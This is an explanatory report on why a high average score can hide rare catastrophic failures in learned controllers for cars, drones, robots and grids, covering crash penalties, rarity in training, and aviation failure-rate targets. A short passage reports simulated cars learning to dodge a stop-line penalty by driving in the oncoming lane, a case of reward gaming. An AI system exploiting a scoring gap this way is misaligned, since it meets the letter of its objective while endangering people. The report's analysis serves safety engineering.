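# Rare failures of learned controllers in safety-critical systems, and why a good average does not rule them out

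## Learned controllers and how they are trained and scored

A learned controller is software that runs a machine or physical process and gets its behaviour from training, whereas older controllers follow rules an engineer wrote. Learned controllers steer cars, fly drones and move robot arms, and researchers also train them to run power grids. Most recent ones are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the controller scores well, and the score is usually an average over many runs of the task.

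A failure can be too rare to change a learned controller's average score much and still matter more than anything else about the car or power grid it controls. How much can we learn from a good average score about the controller's chance of causing a collision, a crash or a blackout during its years in service? Where the average shows too little, which methods of testing, training and backup control can expose such failures or keep them rare enough?

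### One control loop

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-rotor drone on which several programs share the work. One detects objects in the camera image about 30 times a second, and another updates a map of the surroundings about twice a second. A planner chooses a new path about ten times a second, and a flight controller adjusts the motors about 200 times a second to keep the drone on that path.

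Every tenth of a second, the planner takes in the latest estimate of where the drone and the obstacles are and chooses the next stretch of path. By the next cycle, the drone has moved, the wind has pushed it, and other objects have moved too, so the planner starts again from a slightly different situation. A ten-minute flight contains 6,000 of these cycles.

The policy is the rule that maps each observation to an action. In a learned controller, it is a trained neural network. An episode is one complete run of the task, here a flight from take-off to landing or crash. At each step, a formula written by the designer calculates a numerical score called the reward. The return is the total reward over the episode.

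Gammelli and colleagues set their students an exercise that uses such a formula. A drone must cross a 20-by-20 grid and reach a goal within 100 steps. Each step spent away from the goal subtracts 1 point. If time runs out, the drone crashes and loses another 100 points, the price of a replacement. The shortest route takes 29 steps, so a perfect flight has a return of −29, and a drone that never arrives has a return of −200. Gusts from a storm replace the commanded move with a random one about 30% of the time at the starting corner and roughly 80% of the time on the last squares before the goal.

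Because of the storm, the same policy can have a different return on every flight. Designers usually summarize these returns with a single number, the expected return, which is the average over all possible episodes, each weighted by its probability.

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is one possible episode, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the sum in the brackets is simply the return. The weights in the average come from

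$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(u_t \mid x_t)\, p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t),$$

which multiplies the probability of the starting situation $x_0$ by two further probabilities for each step: that the policy picks action $u_t$ in situation $x_t$, and that the world then moves to situation $x_{t+1}$. The designer controls only the first of these two. The wind, the traffic and the behaviour of other people are all in the second.

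The textbook calls this objective risk-neutral because it compares policies only by their average, and notes that it is the most common choice in the literature. In the storm exercise, suppose one policy always arrives in 60 steps, and another arrives in 58 but crashes on one flight in a hundred. The second has the higher expected return (−59.4 against −60), so it counts as the better policy under this objective. Whether it should depends on whether 100 points was the right penalty for a crash.

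### Two ways to produce a policy

For a grid of 400 squares, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly by working backwards from the last step. This works because the designer knows the rules of the storm and the list of situations is short. Neither is true of real machines. If $n$ numbers describe a machine's situation and each can take $M$ values, there are $M^n$ possible situations. A drone's position, speed, tilt and spin in three dimensions already make 12 numbers, and at 100 values each that comes to $10^{24}$ situations. So designers train a policy to do reasonably well across situations that mostly never came up in training.

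Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. The network runs a batch of $N$ episodes, often in a simulator because trial actions on a real machine can be expensive or dangerous, and the training program records the return of each. It then changes the weights so that actions from high-return episodes become more likely and actions from low-return episodes less likely, and repeats the cycle with the new weights. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this kind, the change to the weights $\theta$ is

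$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t^i \mid x_t^i),$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is the return of episode $i$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make an action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. Nobody tells the network which action was correct; it gets only the scores. And the update is itself an average over the episodes in the batch, so an accident that happened in none of them has no influence on it.

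Imitation learning replaces the reward with examples. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, a person drives the car or guides the arm while a computer records each observation and the action the person took. Training then adjusts the network to match the recorded actions as closely as possible. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of driving policies, traces the method back to early systems that turned camera images into steering commands. Later versions also give the network a route command such as "turn left", because the image of a junction does not determine which way to go. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. A known weakness is that training measures error only in situations the expert encountered. Once the network is driving, its own small errors take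 the car into situations the expert never demonstrated, where further errors are more likely. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, was designed around this mismatch. Because of it, low training error is only weak evidence of good driving, although it is necessary.

For that reason, *Physical AI* recommends judging a cloned policy on full runs of the task as well. These trials often produce a success rate, which is an expected return where a finished task earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Imitation learning changes what the network is trained on, but the final score is still an average.

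### Why an engineer cannot check the result line by line

Conventional aircraft software starts from written requirements, typically sentences containing the word "shall". Engineers turn each requirement into a design and each design into code, and a reviewer can trace a requirement to its lines of code and back. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, depends on this traceability.

Neither kind of training produces one. A reward formula specifies how to score an outcome, but not what the controller will do in any particular situation. A set of demonstrations records what an expert did only in the situations that came up. The weights determine what the controller does in every situation, but people cannot read them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a standard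 check on testing is also uninformative for neural networks. For ordinary software, engineers measure what share of the code their tests have exercised. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what aviation certification can teach AI governance, argues that the training process and the weights have replaced the source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also blames this gap on non-determinism, meaning that the same input need not give the same output. That seems less convincing, because a network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs as consistent. The problem is that nobody can trace a given output to a requirement that makes it correct.

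Regulators have responded cautiously. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, considers in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that existing software assurance methods do not cover the shift from programming to learning. For now it will not accept learned components at the two most critical levels of aircraft equipment, and it leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. In the United States, Bezzecchi and colleagues report, the Federal Aviation Administration agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins chose that function partly because it only advises the pilot, who still makes the decision.

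If nobody can understand a policy by inspecting it, most of the evidence about it has to come from running it, in simulation or in the real world, and counting the outcomes.

### Failure, reliability and safety

In this report, a failure is an event the system must not produce, such as a collision, a fall or a blackout, whatever its cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential paper on the subject, sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. In some cases the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so even perfect training would lead to harm. In others the objective was right, but the training data were too few or badly chosen. A collision is a failure in both cases, although the remedies differ.

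Robotics researchers often use the word "failure" more loosely. Agia (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts any run in which a robot does not complete its task, and separates two patterns. In the first, the policy switches erratically between incompatible plans and may hit something. In the second, it behaves consistently but makes no progress, with the arm stalling or drifting off. Agia wants to detect the first kind quickly and sees no need to intervene immediately in the second.

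That difference in urgency reflects an old engineering distinction between reliability and safety. Reliability is the ability to perform a required function for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A system can have either one without the other. A factory arm that welds every part correctly for ten years is reliable, but it is unsafe if it swings across a walkway and cannot sense people. A delivery drone whose software keeps it on the ground whenever two sensors disagree may miss half its deliveries and never hurt anyone, which makes it safe but unreliable.

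The drone in that example is safe because it has somewhere harmless to stop. Once it is in the air over a street, it has to keep flying to stay safe, so the two properties become largely the same. The same holds for a car in the fast lane or a humanoid robot halfway down a staircase. A power grid is the most extreme case, because shutting it down is the failure its controller exists to prevent. Engineers specify the requirement for such systems as a failure rate or as the probability of at least one failure during a stated period of operation.

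### What the controller decides in four settings

| Setting | What the policy observes | What it decides | One episode | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Camera and other sensor readings, a route command | Steering and acceleration | A trip | Collision |
| Drone | Position, speed, nearby obstacles | The next stretch of path, or motor commands | A flight | Crash, leaving the permitted altitude band |
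| Robot arm or humanoid | Camera images, joint angles, an instruction | The next few hand positions or joint movements | One attempt at a task | Striking a person, a fall |
| Power grid | Demand, generator output, the load on each line | Which lines to connect, how much each generator or battery supplies | A simulated day | Blackout |

A controller can be learned in whole or in part. In some vehicles, one network handles everything from the camera image to the steering command, while in others it is a single component and engineers write the rest by hand. Controllers also act at different rates. A grid controller might act every few minutes, whereas many robot policies plan in short bursts. Agia describes policies that predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, then take a new observation and predict a new sequence.

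Some of the limits on these machines apply at every moment. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a minimum distance between a car and its surroundings, an altitude band for a drone, and a maximum torque for a robot's joints. Exceeding the torque limit even once can damage the hardware beyond repair. Expected return cannot directly express such a limit, because it adds up rewards within each episode and then averages across episodes. A designer can penalize each violation, but the penalty is then added to the same sum as all the other rewards.

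Designers also cannot easily list in advance the situations in which a learned policy will break such a limit. The most capable robot-arm policies, which developers adapt from large models trained on images and text, are still sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, and even the wording of an instruction. Agia concludes that some of the resulting failures may be impossible to anticipate, and that strong results in controlled tests differ fundamentally from reliability in use.

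## How a high average can hide rare disasters

In the storm exercise, the policy that crashed on one flight in a hundred still had the higher expected return. A few hundred test flights would almost certainly have exposed those crashes. With much rarer failures the average can be just as misleading, and the test may show nothing wrong. The argument has four steps:

1. An average does not fix the shape of a distribution. Very different sets of outcomes can have the same average, and some of them include disasters.
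2. A failure that has probability $p$ and costs $L$ points lowers the average by only $pL$. When $p$ is small, a slight gain on ordinary episodes can make up for it.
3. Training and testing use a limited number of episodes. If a failure happens less than once per sample on average, many samples will contain none at all.
4. Without a failure in the sample, training does not discourage it and testing does not reveal it, so it can survive both.

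A high average can hide poor performance on hard cases, even without rare events. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tested driving networks in a simulator whose scenes are graded from easy to extreme. Their best network had the highest average score in the comparison, 38.5, while the same network design trained on human driving averaged 35.7. On the extreme scenes, however, the network with the highest average scored 21.6 and the human-trained one scored 32.5.

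An average does rule out some things. Suppose no episode can return more than $M$ and every crash returns $-C$. If the average is $m$, then

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \frac{M - m}{M + C},$$

because more frequent crashes would drag the average below $m$. With a maximum of 102, a crash at −1,000 and an average of 100.9, the crash probability can be at most one in a thousand. To guarantee one in a million, the average would have to lie within about 0.001 points of the maximum. A little heavy traffic costs a car more than that, so the guarantee is rarely of practical use unless the penalty is enormous.

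### Two policies compared

Two hypothetical driving policies are scored in points per trip. Policy A is slightly quicker and earns 102 points on a normal trip, but it crashes once in 1,000 trips. Policy B earns 100 points on a normal trip and crashes once in a million. A trip that ends in a crash earns −1,000 points instead.

$$J(A) = 0.999 \times 102 - 0.001 \times 1{,}000 \approx 100.9$$

$$J(B) = 0.999999 \times 100 - 0.000001 \times 1{,}000 \approx 100.0$$

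A has the higher expected return because its speed adds 2 points per trip, while its crashes subtract about 1.1. But a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would have about ten crashes a day with A and one every hundred days with B.

The ranking depends on the score for a crash:

| Return on a crash trip | Expected return of A | Expected return of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 100.9 | 100.0 | A |
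| −1,900 | 100.0 | 100.0 | Equal |
| −10,000 | 91.9 | 100.0 | B |
| −1,000,000 | −898.1 | 99.0 | B |

The cars don't change from row to row. A designer who picks −1,000 because it is a large round number has chosen A, probably without knowing it.

### Putting the right price on a crash

An economist could object that the problem is the size of the penalty for a crash, not the use of an average. If a crash is a thousand times worse than its penalty implies, the designer should make the penalty a thousand times larger, and the policy with the higher expected return will then be the one we want. This objection is serious because, under the standard axioms of decision theory, a person with consistent preferences among risky options chooses as if maximizing an expected value on some scale, so a correct penalty for a crash ought to exist.

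*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses one of those axioms to calculate how much crash risk a reward formula implies is acceptable. It compares a car that completes its trip, one that stays parked and one that crashes halfway. If the crash scores lowest and the completed trip highest, driving and staying parked have the same expected return at some crash probability. In the example above, where a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −1,000, that probability is 9%. To match the preferences of someone who would refuse to travel at a crash risk above one in a million, the penalty would have to be roughly 100 million points.

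Published formulas were nowhere near that. Knox and colleagues examined reward formulas from research on reinforcement learning for driving, and nine of them contained enough detail for the calculation. Seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to never leaving the parking space. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

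Low crash penalties have a practical purpose. A policy drives badly early in training, so with a realistic penalty its best option is to stand still, where it learns nothing about driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. The eight research groups that told them how they had designed their rewards had all instead adjusted the weights by trial and error until training produced a satisfactory policy. A penalty chosen that way reflects what helps the algorithm learn, and may have little to do with the harm a crash does.

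Those formulas date from 2021 or earlier, but more recent work also uses small crash penalties. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies that they eventually want to run on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds of driving apart. At the highest penalty setting, a car that collides at 36 km/h loses 2 points, which is what it earns from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. The effective penalty is larger because the collision also ends the run, so the car loses any points it would have earned afterwards.

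A reward formula can also omit a penalty by accident. The Tartu simulator penalized cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to avoid the line by driving around it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations from a benchmark test and attributed about 16% to this maneuver. Most of the others came from a mismatch between the training rules and the benchmark's rules.

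Now suppose the designer gets the price right, and that in the example it is a million points. B's expected return is then almost 1,000 points higher than A's. But nobody can observe an expected return directly. A tester who runs A for 1,000 episodes has a probability of

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

of seeing no crash. In those 37% of tests, A averages exactly 102 and beats B, which can never average more than 100. The true figure for A is −898. Raising the penalty to a billion would make this mistake a thousand times more costly and leave the 37% unchanged, because the penalty only enters the average if a crash occurs. For B the same test is almost empty: 99.9% of such runs contain no crash, so they could not distinguish B from a policy that crashes ten times as often. A later section covers how many failure-free episodes a given claim requires.

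People tend to confuse three separate faults: a wrong penalty for disasters, too few samples, and risk neutrality. Correcting the penalty fixes the first, at least in principle, but it doesn't make up for too few samples.

Risk neutrality is harder to judge. It treats a certain loss of 1 point as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million. If that seems wrong for a particular disaster, the designer can increase its penalty, but this brings back the first problem. A larger penalty also doesn't help when the harm depends on how failures combine. Ten crashes in one afternoon from the same software fault add the same amount to a sum of returns as ten unrelated crashes over ten years. A city or a regulator would not regard them as equivalent, and no penalty per crash can express the difference.

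With any fixed crash penalty, a policy can also offset its crashes by earning more points on normal trips. If the penalty were a million points per crash, a policy that crashed once in 1,000 trips would again outrank B if it earned 1,101 points on a normal trip. When the requirement is a maximum probability of failure, a policy should have to meet it no matter how fast it is.

Some designers replace the penalty with a cost budget, which limits the amount of unsafe behaviour per episode. The limit usually applies to the average across episodes, so it has the same weakness. A policy with 999 episodes of no unsafe behaviour and one episode with 1,000 units of it averages 1 unit, which meets a budget of 1. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call this "expectation myopia", since the safe episodes offset the catastrophic one. They add that the tail of rare, severe failures is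 hard to measure during training, because each update changes the policy and the recorded failures came from earlier versions.

### Why rare events teach a policy so little

Too few samples would be a smaller worry if training removed rare failures before anyone had to test for them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that training is badly suited to this. Write $Y_i$ for what one episode, or one moment within it, contributes to the average that makes up each update, and suppose that only a small fraction $p$ of the data concerns safety-critical events. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the ideal update:

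$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbb{1}[i \text{ is critical}].$$

The estimate on the left is ordinary training. The one on the right sets every routine contribution to zero. If the routine contributions cancel out on average, both estimates have the same expected value, but ordinary training is much noisier:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu) \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu).$$

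If one item in a million is critical, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least a million times larger. The proof also assumes that critical and routine contributions have the same typical size. Liu and Feng consider this roughly true early in training, when the weights are still close to random.

They describe this growth as exponential, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold drop in probability widens the gap between the two estimates at least tenfold. The theorem does not show that the noise itself rises as crashes become rarer. If the penalty stays fixed, the noise stays about the same while the useful part of the update shrinks. An earlier version, Liu and Feng (2022), *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, mentions this falling signal-to-noise ratio, which seems a better description of the problem. A larger penalty strengthens the signal, but the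 noise from the occasional crash grows in proportion.

As a policy becomes safer, it therefore has fewer crashes to learn from. If policy B trains in batches of 1,000 trips, about one batch in a thousand contains a crash. The updates from the other 999 batches depend on speed, comfort and whatever else the reward formula measures.

One fix is to throw away the routine data, but this is hard to do well because someone has to decide which data are critical. Crashes alone are not enough, according to the 2022 version. Training also needs the near misses that the policy got through safely, because the update has to reflect what worked as well as what failed. Even a drive that ends in a crash may be routine until its last few seconds.

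*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) confirms that rarity holds back training in practice, and offers a partial remedy. The researchers, at Apple, trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, in a world where the same network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian. As training went on, orderly driving came to dominate the data. The network could already predict how such stretches would turn out, so they barely changed its weights. The researchers therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, keeping those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

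In a long simulated test, the finished policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. It had trained over about 500 times that distance, or 1.6 billion kilometres, so it had plenty of chances to learn from events that rare. But the test conditions were favourable, because the researchers reduced the random disturbances and set every road user to put safety first. They make no claim about performance on real roads. Even this much training would include few examples of rarer events. In 2022 Liu and Feng put the human rate at about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and at that rate 1.6 billion kilometres would contain only about ten.

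Another advantage of self-play, in which copies of a policy train by driving among each other, is that the cars keep getting into new kinds of trouble as their behaviour changes. Rowe and colleagues note that this produces dangerous encounters that hardly ever appear in recordings of human driving. Companies that already operate driverless cars also rely heavily on simulation. Waymo (2026) calls it impossible to find every unusual case on the road, and describes an automated critic that reviews millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions of simulated ones.

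More simulated experience does not reduce every kind of failure at the same pace. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares policies trained on different numbers of maps. In one test setting, going from 10,000 maps to 50,000 raised the average driving score from 0.876 to 0.893 and reduced collisions of all kinds from 9.0% to 7.6%, but collisions in which the policy was at fault went from 3.2% to 3.8%. The stated uncertainty on each at-fault figure is 0.4 points, so the increase may not be real, but the measured rate did not fall as the better score might suggest. These collisions were common enough to count, whereas a one-in-a-million failure would not have shown up in the table.

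Liu and Feng note, as a reason for some optimism, that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours without needing a collection of crashes to learn from. A network that generalized as well as people do could avoid accidents it had never experienced. So rarity is an obstacle for training that depends on examples of the failure itself, and the theorem does not prove that no learned controller can become safe.

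### Equal averages, different tails

Two policies can have the same measured average even though one is much closer to failure. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues studied this with simulated walking and running robots. They took 600 policies from training runs of three popular algorithms and made 1,000 variants of each policy, each a single training update away from the original. They then ran each variant for up to 1,000 steps.

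Many policies were not robust, since some of their 1,000 variants performed noticeably worse than the original. Among policies with similar average returns, the share of variants whose return fell below half of the most common value ranged from almost zero to roughly 10%.

The failures were sudden. A failing variant usually collected reward at almost exactly the same rate as a successful one until it made a misstep. In one task it then fell, which ended the episode, and in another it got stuck in a position where it earned little reward and only sometimes recovered. Of two policies for a one-legged hopping robot, the more fragile one had a curved, unsteady gait that was sometimes faster, while the sturdier one hopped upright. This pair resembles policies A and B, except that here training produced the difference by itself.

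The study measured the bad tail across slightly different policies, each starting from the same position in a simulator without randomness. For a car with frozen weights, the tail that matters is the one across many episodes of a single finished policy, which the study did not measure. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy which tolerates small changes to its weights may also cope better with unexpected disturbances in use. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. They did show that average return does not capture a real difference between policies, and that stopping training one update later can turn a working controller into a failing one.

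Later work supports the finding but shows that the remedy does not always work. Rahn and colleagues had proposed rejecting any update that made the worst outcomes among a policy's neighbours worse. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tested this on four simulated robots. Compared with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, it narrowed the spread of returns after one update on three robots and widened it on the fourth. Their own method, which penalizes actions whose predicted returns include extreme values, cut the spread by 75% on a two-legged walker at a similar average return. On the fourth robot, it also widened the spread, by more than half.

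The training method seems to matter as well. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports how much a policy's weights can be perturbed before it fails its task. Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well, produced policies that tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies trained with PPO did. The range is wide because the ratio depends on how failure is defined. The tasks were small control problems and grid puzzles, so the exact ratio probably means little for a car's controller.

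### A learned precaution can fade

The most direct test of the objection about penalties is an experiment in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), which used the Atari game Pong. The experiment counted it as a catastrophe whenever the player's paddle came too close to the bottom of the screen. This is harmless in the real game, but it served as a stand-in for something dangerous. A person watched the learning program for about four hours and blocked every such move. One version of the program then continued training with nobody blocking it, but with a penalty for each catastrophe that was larger than the most it could earn in an episode, so no reward in that episode could make up for one.

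The program learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate at which it caused them levelled off above zero. To find out why, the researchers studied another version of the setup, in which an automatic blocker had replaced the person, and counted how many catastrophes the program attempted per episode. They varied whether the program kept learning, and whether it picked its actions partly at random or always took the one it rated most probable.

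| How the program chose actions | Learning continued | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off the learning lowered the rate of catastrophes. Removing the random choices while learning continued made things worse, so they were not the main cause. Saunders and colleagues found that in an ordinary program that had already mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3.

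A program that has learned to avoid a dangerous mistake can start making it again, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Once the program avoids the mistake, its recent experience contains almost no examples of it. Some later updates, made to improve other behavior, also change the weights that kept the dangerous action improbable. Nothing corrects this until the program makes the mistake again and is penalized.

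The Pong experiment also shows how quickly examples of catastrophes become scarce. At first, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, but after 200,000 frames of play the rate had fallen to about one in 100,000. A person took four hours to label the 120 catastrophes needed to train the automatic blocker. The researchers calculated that this would have taken 110 days at the later rate.

In a second game, Space Invaders, no single penalty could outweigh the points from a whole episode, because the training algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1. A large penalty in the reward formula is useful only if the algorithm can handle numbers of that size.

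The algorithms are nearly a decade old and the catastrophe was artificial, so the rates in the table should not be applied to current vehicles or robots. The mechanism still matters wherever a controller keeps learning. Many developers freeze a policy's weights before deployment, and a frozen policy cannot forget. But they still have to choose which version to freeze, and they have to choose again after each round of retraining. Two versions of the Pong program could play equally well even if, in the situation that invites the dangerous move, one almost certainly avoids it and the other makes it three times in ten. If that situation seldom arises, the average score will not distinguish them.

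## Requirements stated as a failure probability over a period of time

The longer a policy drives, the more likely it is to have crashed, but its expected return stays the same. In the driving example, policy A crashes on one trip in a thousand and policy B on one trip in a million. If each makes two trips a day for a year, A has a 52% chance of at least one crash and B has a 0.07% chance, although A had the higher average score.

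Reliability engineers state a requirement as a period of operation and the highest acceptable probability of failure within it, such as "at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours". The period matters because the chance of failure grows with operating time, and a machine that fails once a century on average will almost certainly fail within a thousand years. The requirement also needs a probability because no real machine is certain to last ten hours.

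The pair also needs a list of conditions, because a figure established on dry motorways does not carry over to snow.

Three quantities come up repeatedly:

- The failure rate, written $\lambda$, is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or decision.
- The mission failure probability is the probability of at least one failure during a stated period of operation.
- The mean time to failure is the average operating time before the first failure. If the failure rate is constant, it equals $1/\lambda$.

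People often misread mean time to failure. A drone with a constant failure rate and a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours has a 63% chance of failing before it reaches 1,000 hours. For a ten-hour mission, the relevant figure is its 1% chance of failing during those ten hours.

Airlines publish accident rates per flight and per departure as well as per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers to measure by time, arguing that people experience risk as time exposed to it.

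### From one decision to a whole mission

Tests of learned systems usually measure errors per image, per decision or per episode, while safety requirements limit the probability of failure over an hour or a mission. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same mismatch for ordinary software and derives a conversion between the two kinds of measure.

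Suppose each decision has a probability $p$ of causing a failure, whatever happened before. The system gets through one decision safely with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ decisions with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it makes $K$ decisions per hour for $t$ hours, then $n = Kt$, and the probability of at least one failure is

$$P(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Ktp}.$$

The approximation is very close when $p$ is small. It also shows that the failure rate per hour is simply $\lambda = Kp$. Turning the formula around gives the reliability that each decision needs:

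$$p = \frac{-\ln(1 - P)}{Kt}.$$

Butler and Finelli worked through a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, for a system that makes ten decisions a second. Ten hours contain 360,000 decisions, so

$$p = \frac{-\ln(1-10^{-9})}{360{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-15}.$$

That is about three failures in every $10^{15}$ decisions. The mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, or more than a million years.

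The next table applies the formula to the planner in the drone example, which also makes ten decisions a second.

| Failure probability per decision | Ten-minute flight | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.6% | 30% | Almost certain |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.0006% | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| $10^{-12}$ | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-11}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-7}$ |

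A planner that handles 999,999 out of a million decisions safely would look almost perfect in most machine-learning tests, but at about ten decisions per second it would fail about once every 28 hours of flight.

Here $p$ is the probability that a decision causes a failure, not the probability that the decision is wrong. A drone can choose a slightly bad path and correct it a tenth of a second later. An error rate measured on single images may therefore overstate the danger, and converting it into a failure rate requires knowing how often the system recovers.

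A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes only 120 decisions in ten hours, so it could meet the same requirement with a $p$ 3,000 times larger. But each bad decision stays in force for five minutes.

### When hazards come in clusters

The formula holds only if $p$ stays the same and each decision's outcome is independent of the others. A program doesn't wear out, and a given fault is either there or not. Butler and Finelli argue that probability still applies to software because its inputs from the outside world are unpredictable, and occasionally one triggers a fault. The same reasoning applies to a network with frozen weights.

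But real inputs are not independent. Two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. Hazards also cluster over longer periods, such as a foggy morning or an icy week.

A constant rate also implies that the chance of failure does not depend on past operation, a property called memorylessness. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the counterexample of an operating system that is microseconds from an inevitable crash. Its chance of failing in the next few microseconds is 1, whereas just after start-up it was close to 0. A car that has begun to slide is in a similar position. The paper discusses one way round this problem, which is to treat each complete run from start-up to shut-down as a single trial. For a learned controller, that means counting failures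 per episode.

If the rate varies, the failure probability depends on its total over the mission:

$$P(t) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds\right).$$

If a car fails once per million hours on clear roads and once per thousand hours on ice, and 1% of its driving time is on ice, its average failure rate is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. Over a ten-hour drive, the failure probability is one in 100,000 on clear roads and one in 100 on ice, so the average rate overstates the risk on clear roads and understates it on ice. A company that tested only on clear roads would underestimate the average rate by a factor of 11 and the rate on ice by a factor of 1,000.

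Clustering can also make the formula too pessimistic. If the average rate is correct but failures arrive in groups, the chance of having any failure in a mission is lower than the formula gives, because the same number of failures falls into fewer missions, each of which may have several.

Some clusters of failures come from a dependency that nobody knew about. Ladkin describes software whose developer had tried to avoid relying on GPS and assured the assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. If many copies were in service, a single jammer could disable every one within range.

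### Aviation targets

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for makers of large aircraft, bases the acceptable probability of a failure on the severity of its outcome.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About $10^{-3}$ | One or more times in each aircraft's life |
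| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About $10^{-5}$ | Several times across a number of aircraft of one type |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About $10^{-7}$ | A few times across all aircraft of one type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ | Never in the life of all aircraft of one type |

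Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. For minor failures, the number is only a reference value, and manufacturers do not have to prove that they meet it.

The figure of $10^{-9}$ comes from rough arithmetic for Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. It concluded that all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Checking that total directly was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, $10^{-9}$ per hour. The $10^{-9}$ limit therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

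EASA plans to use the same figure for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

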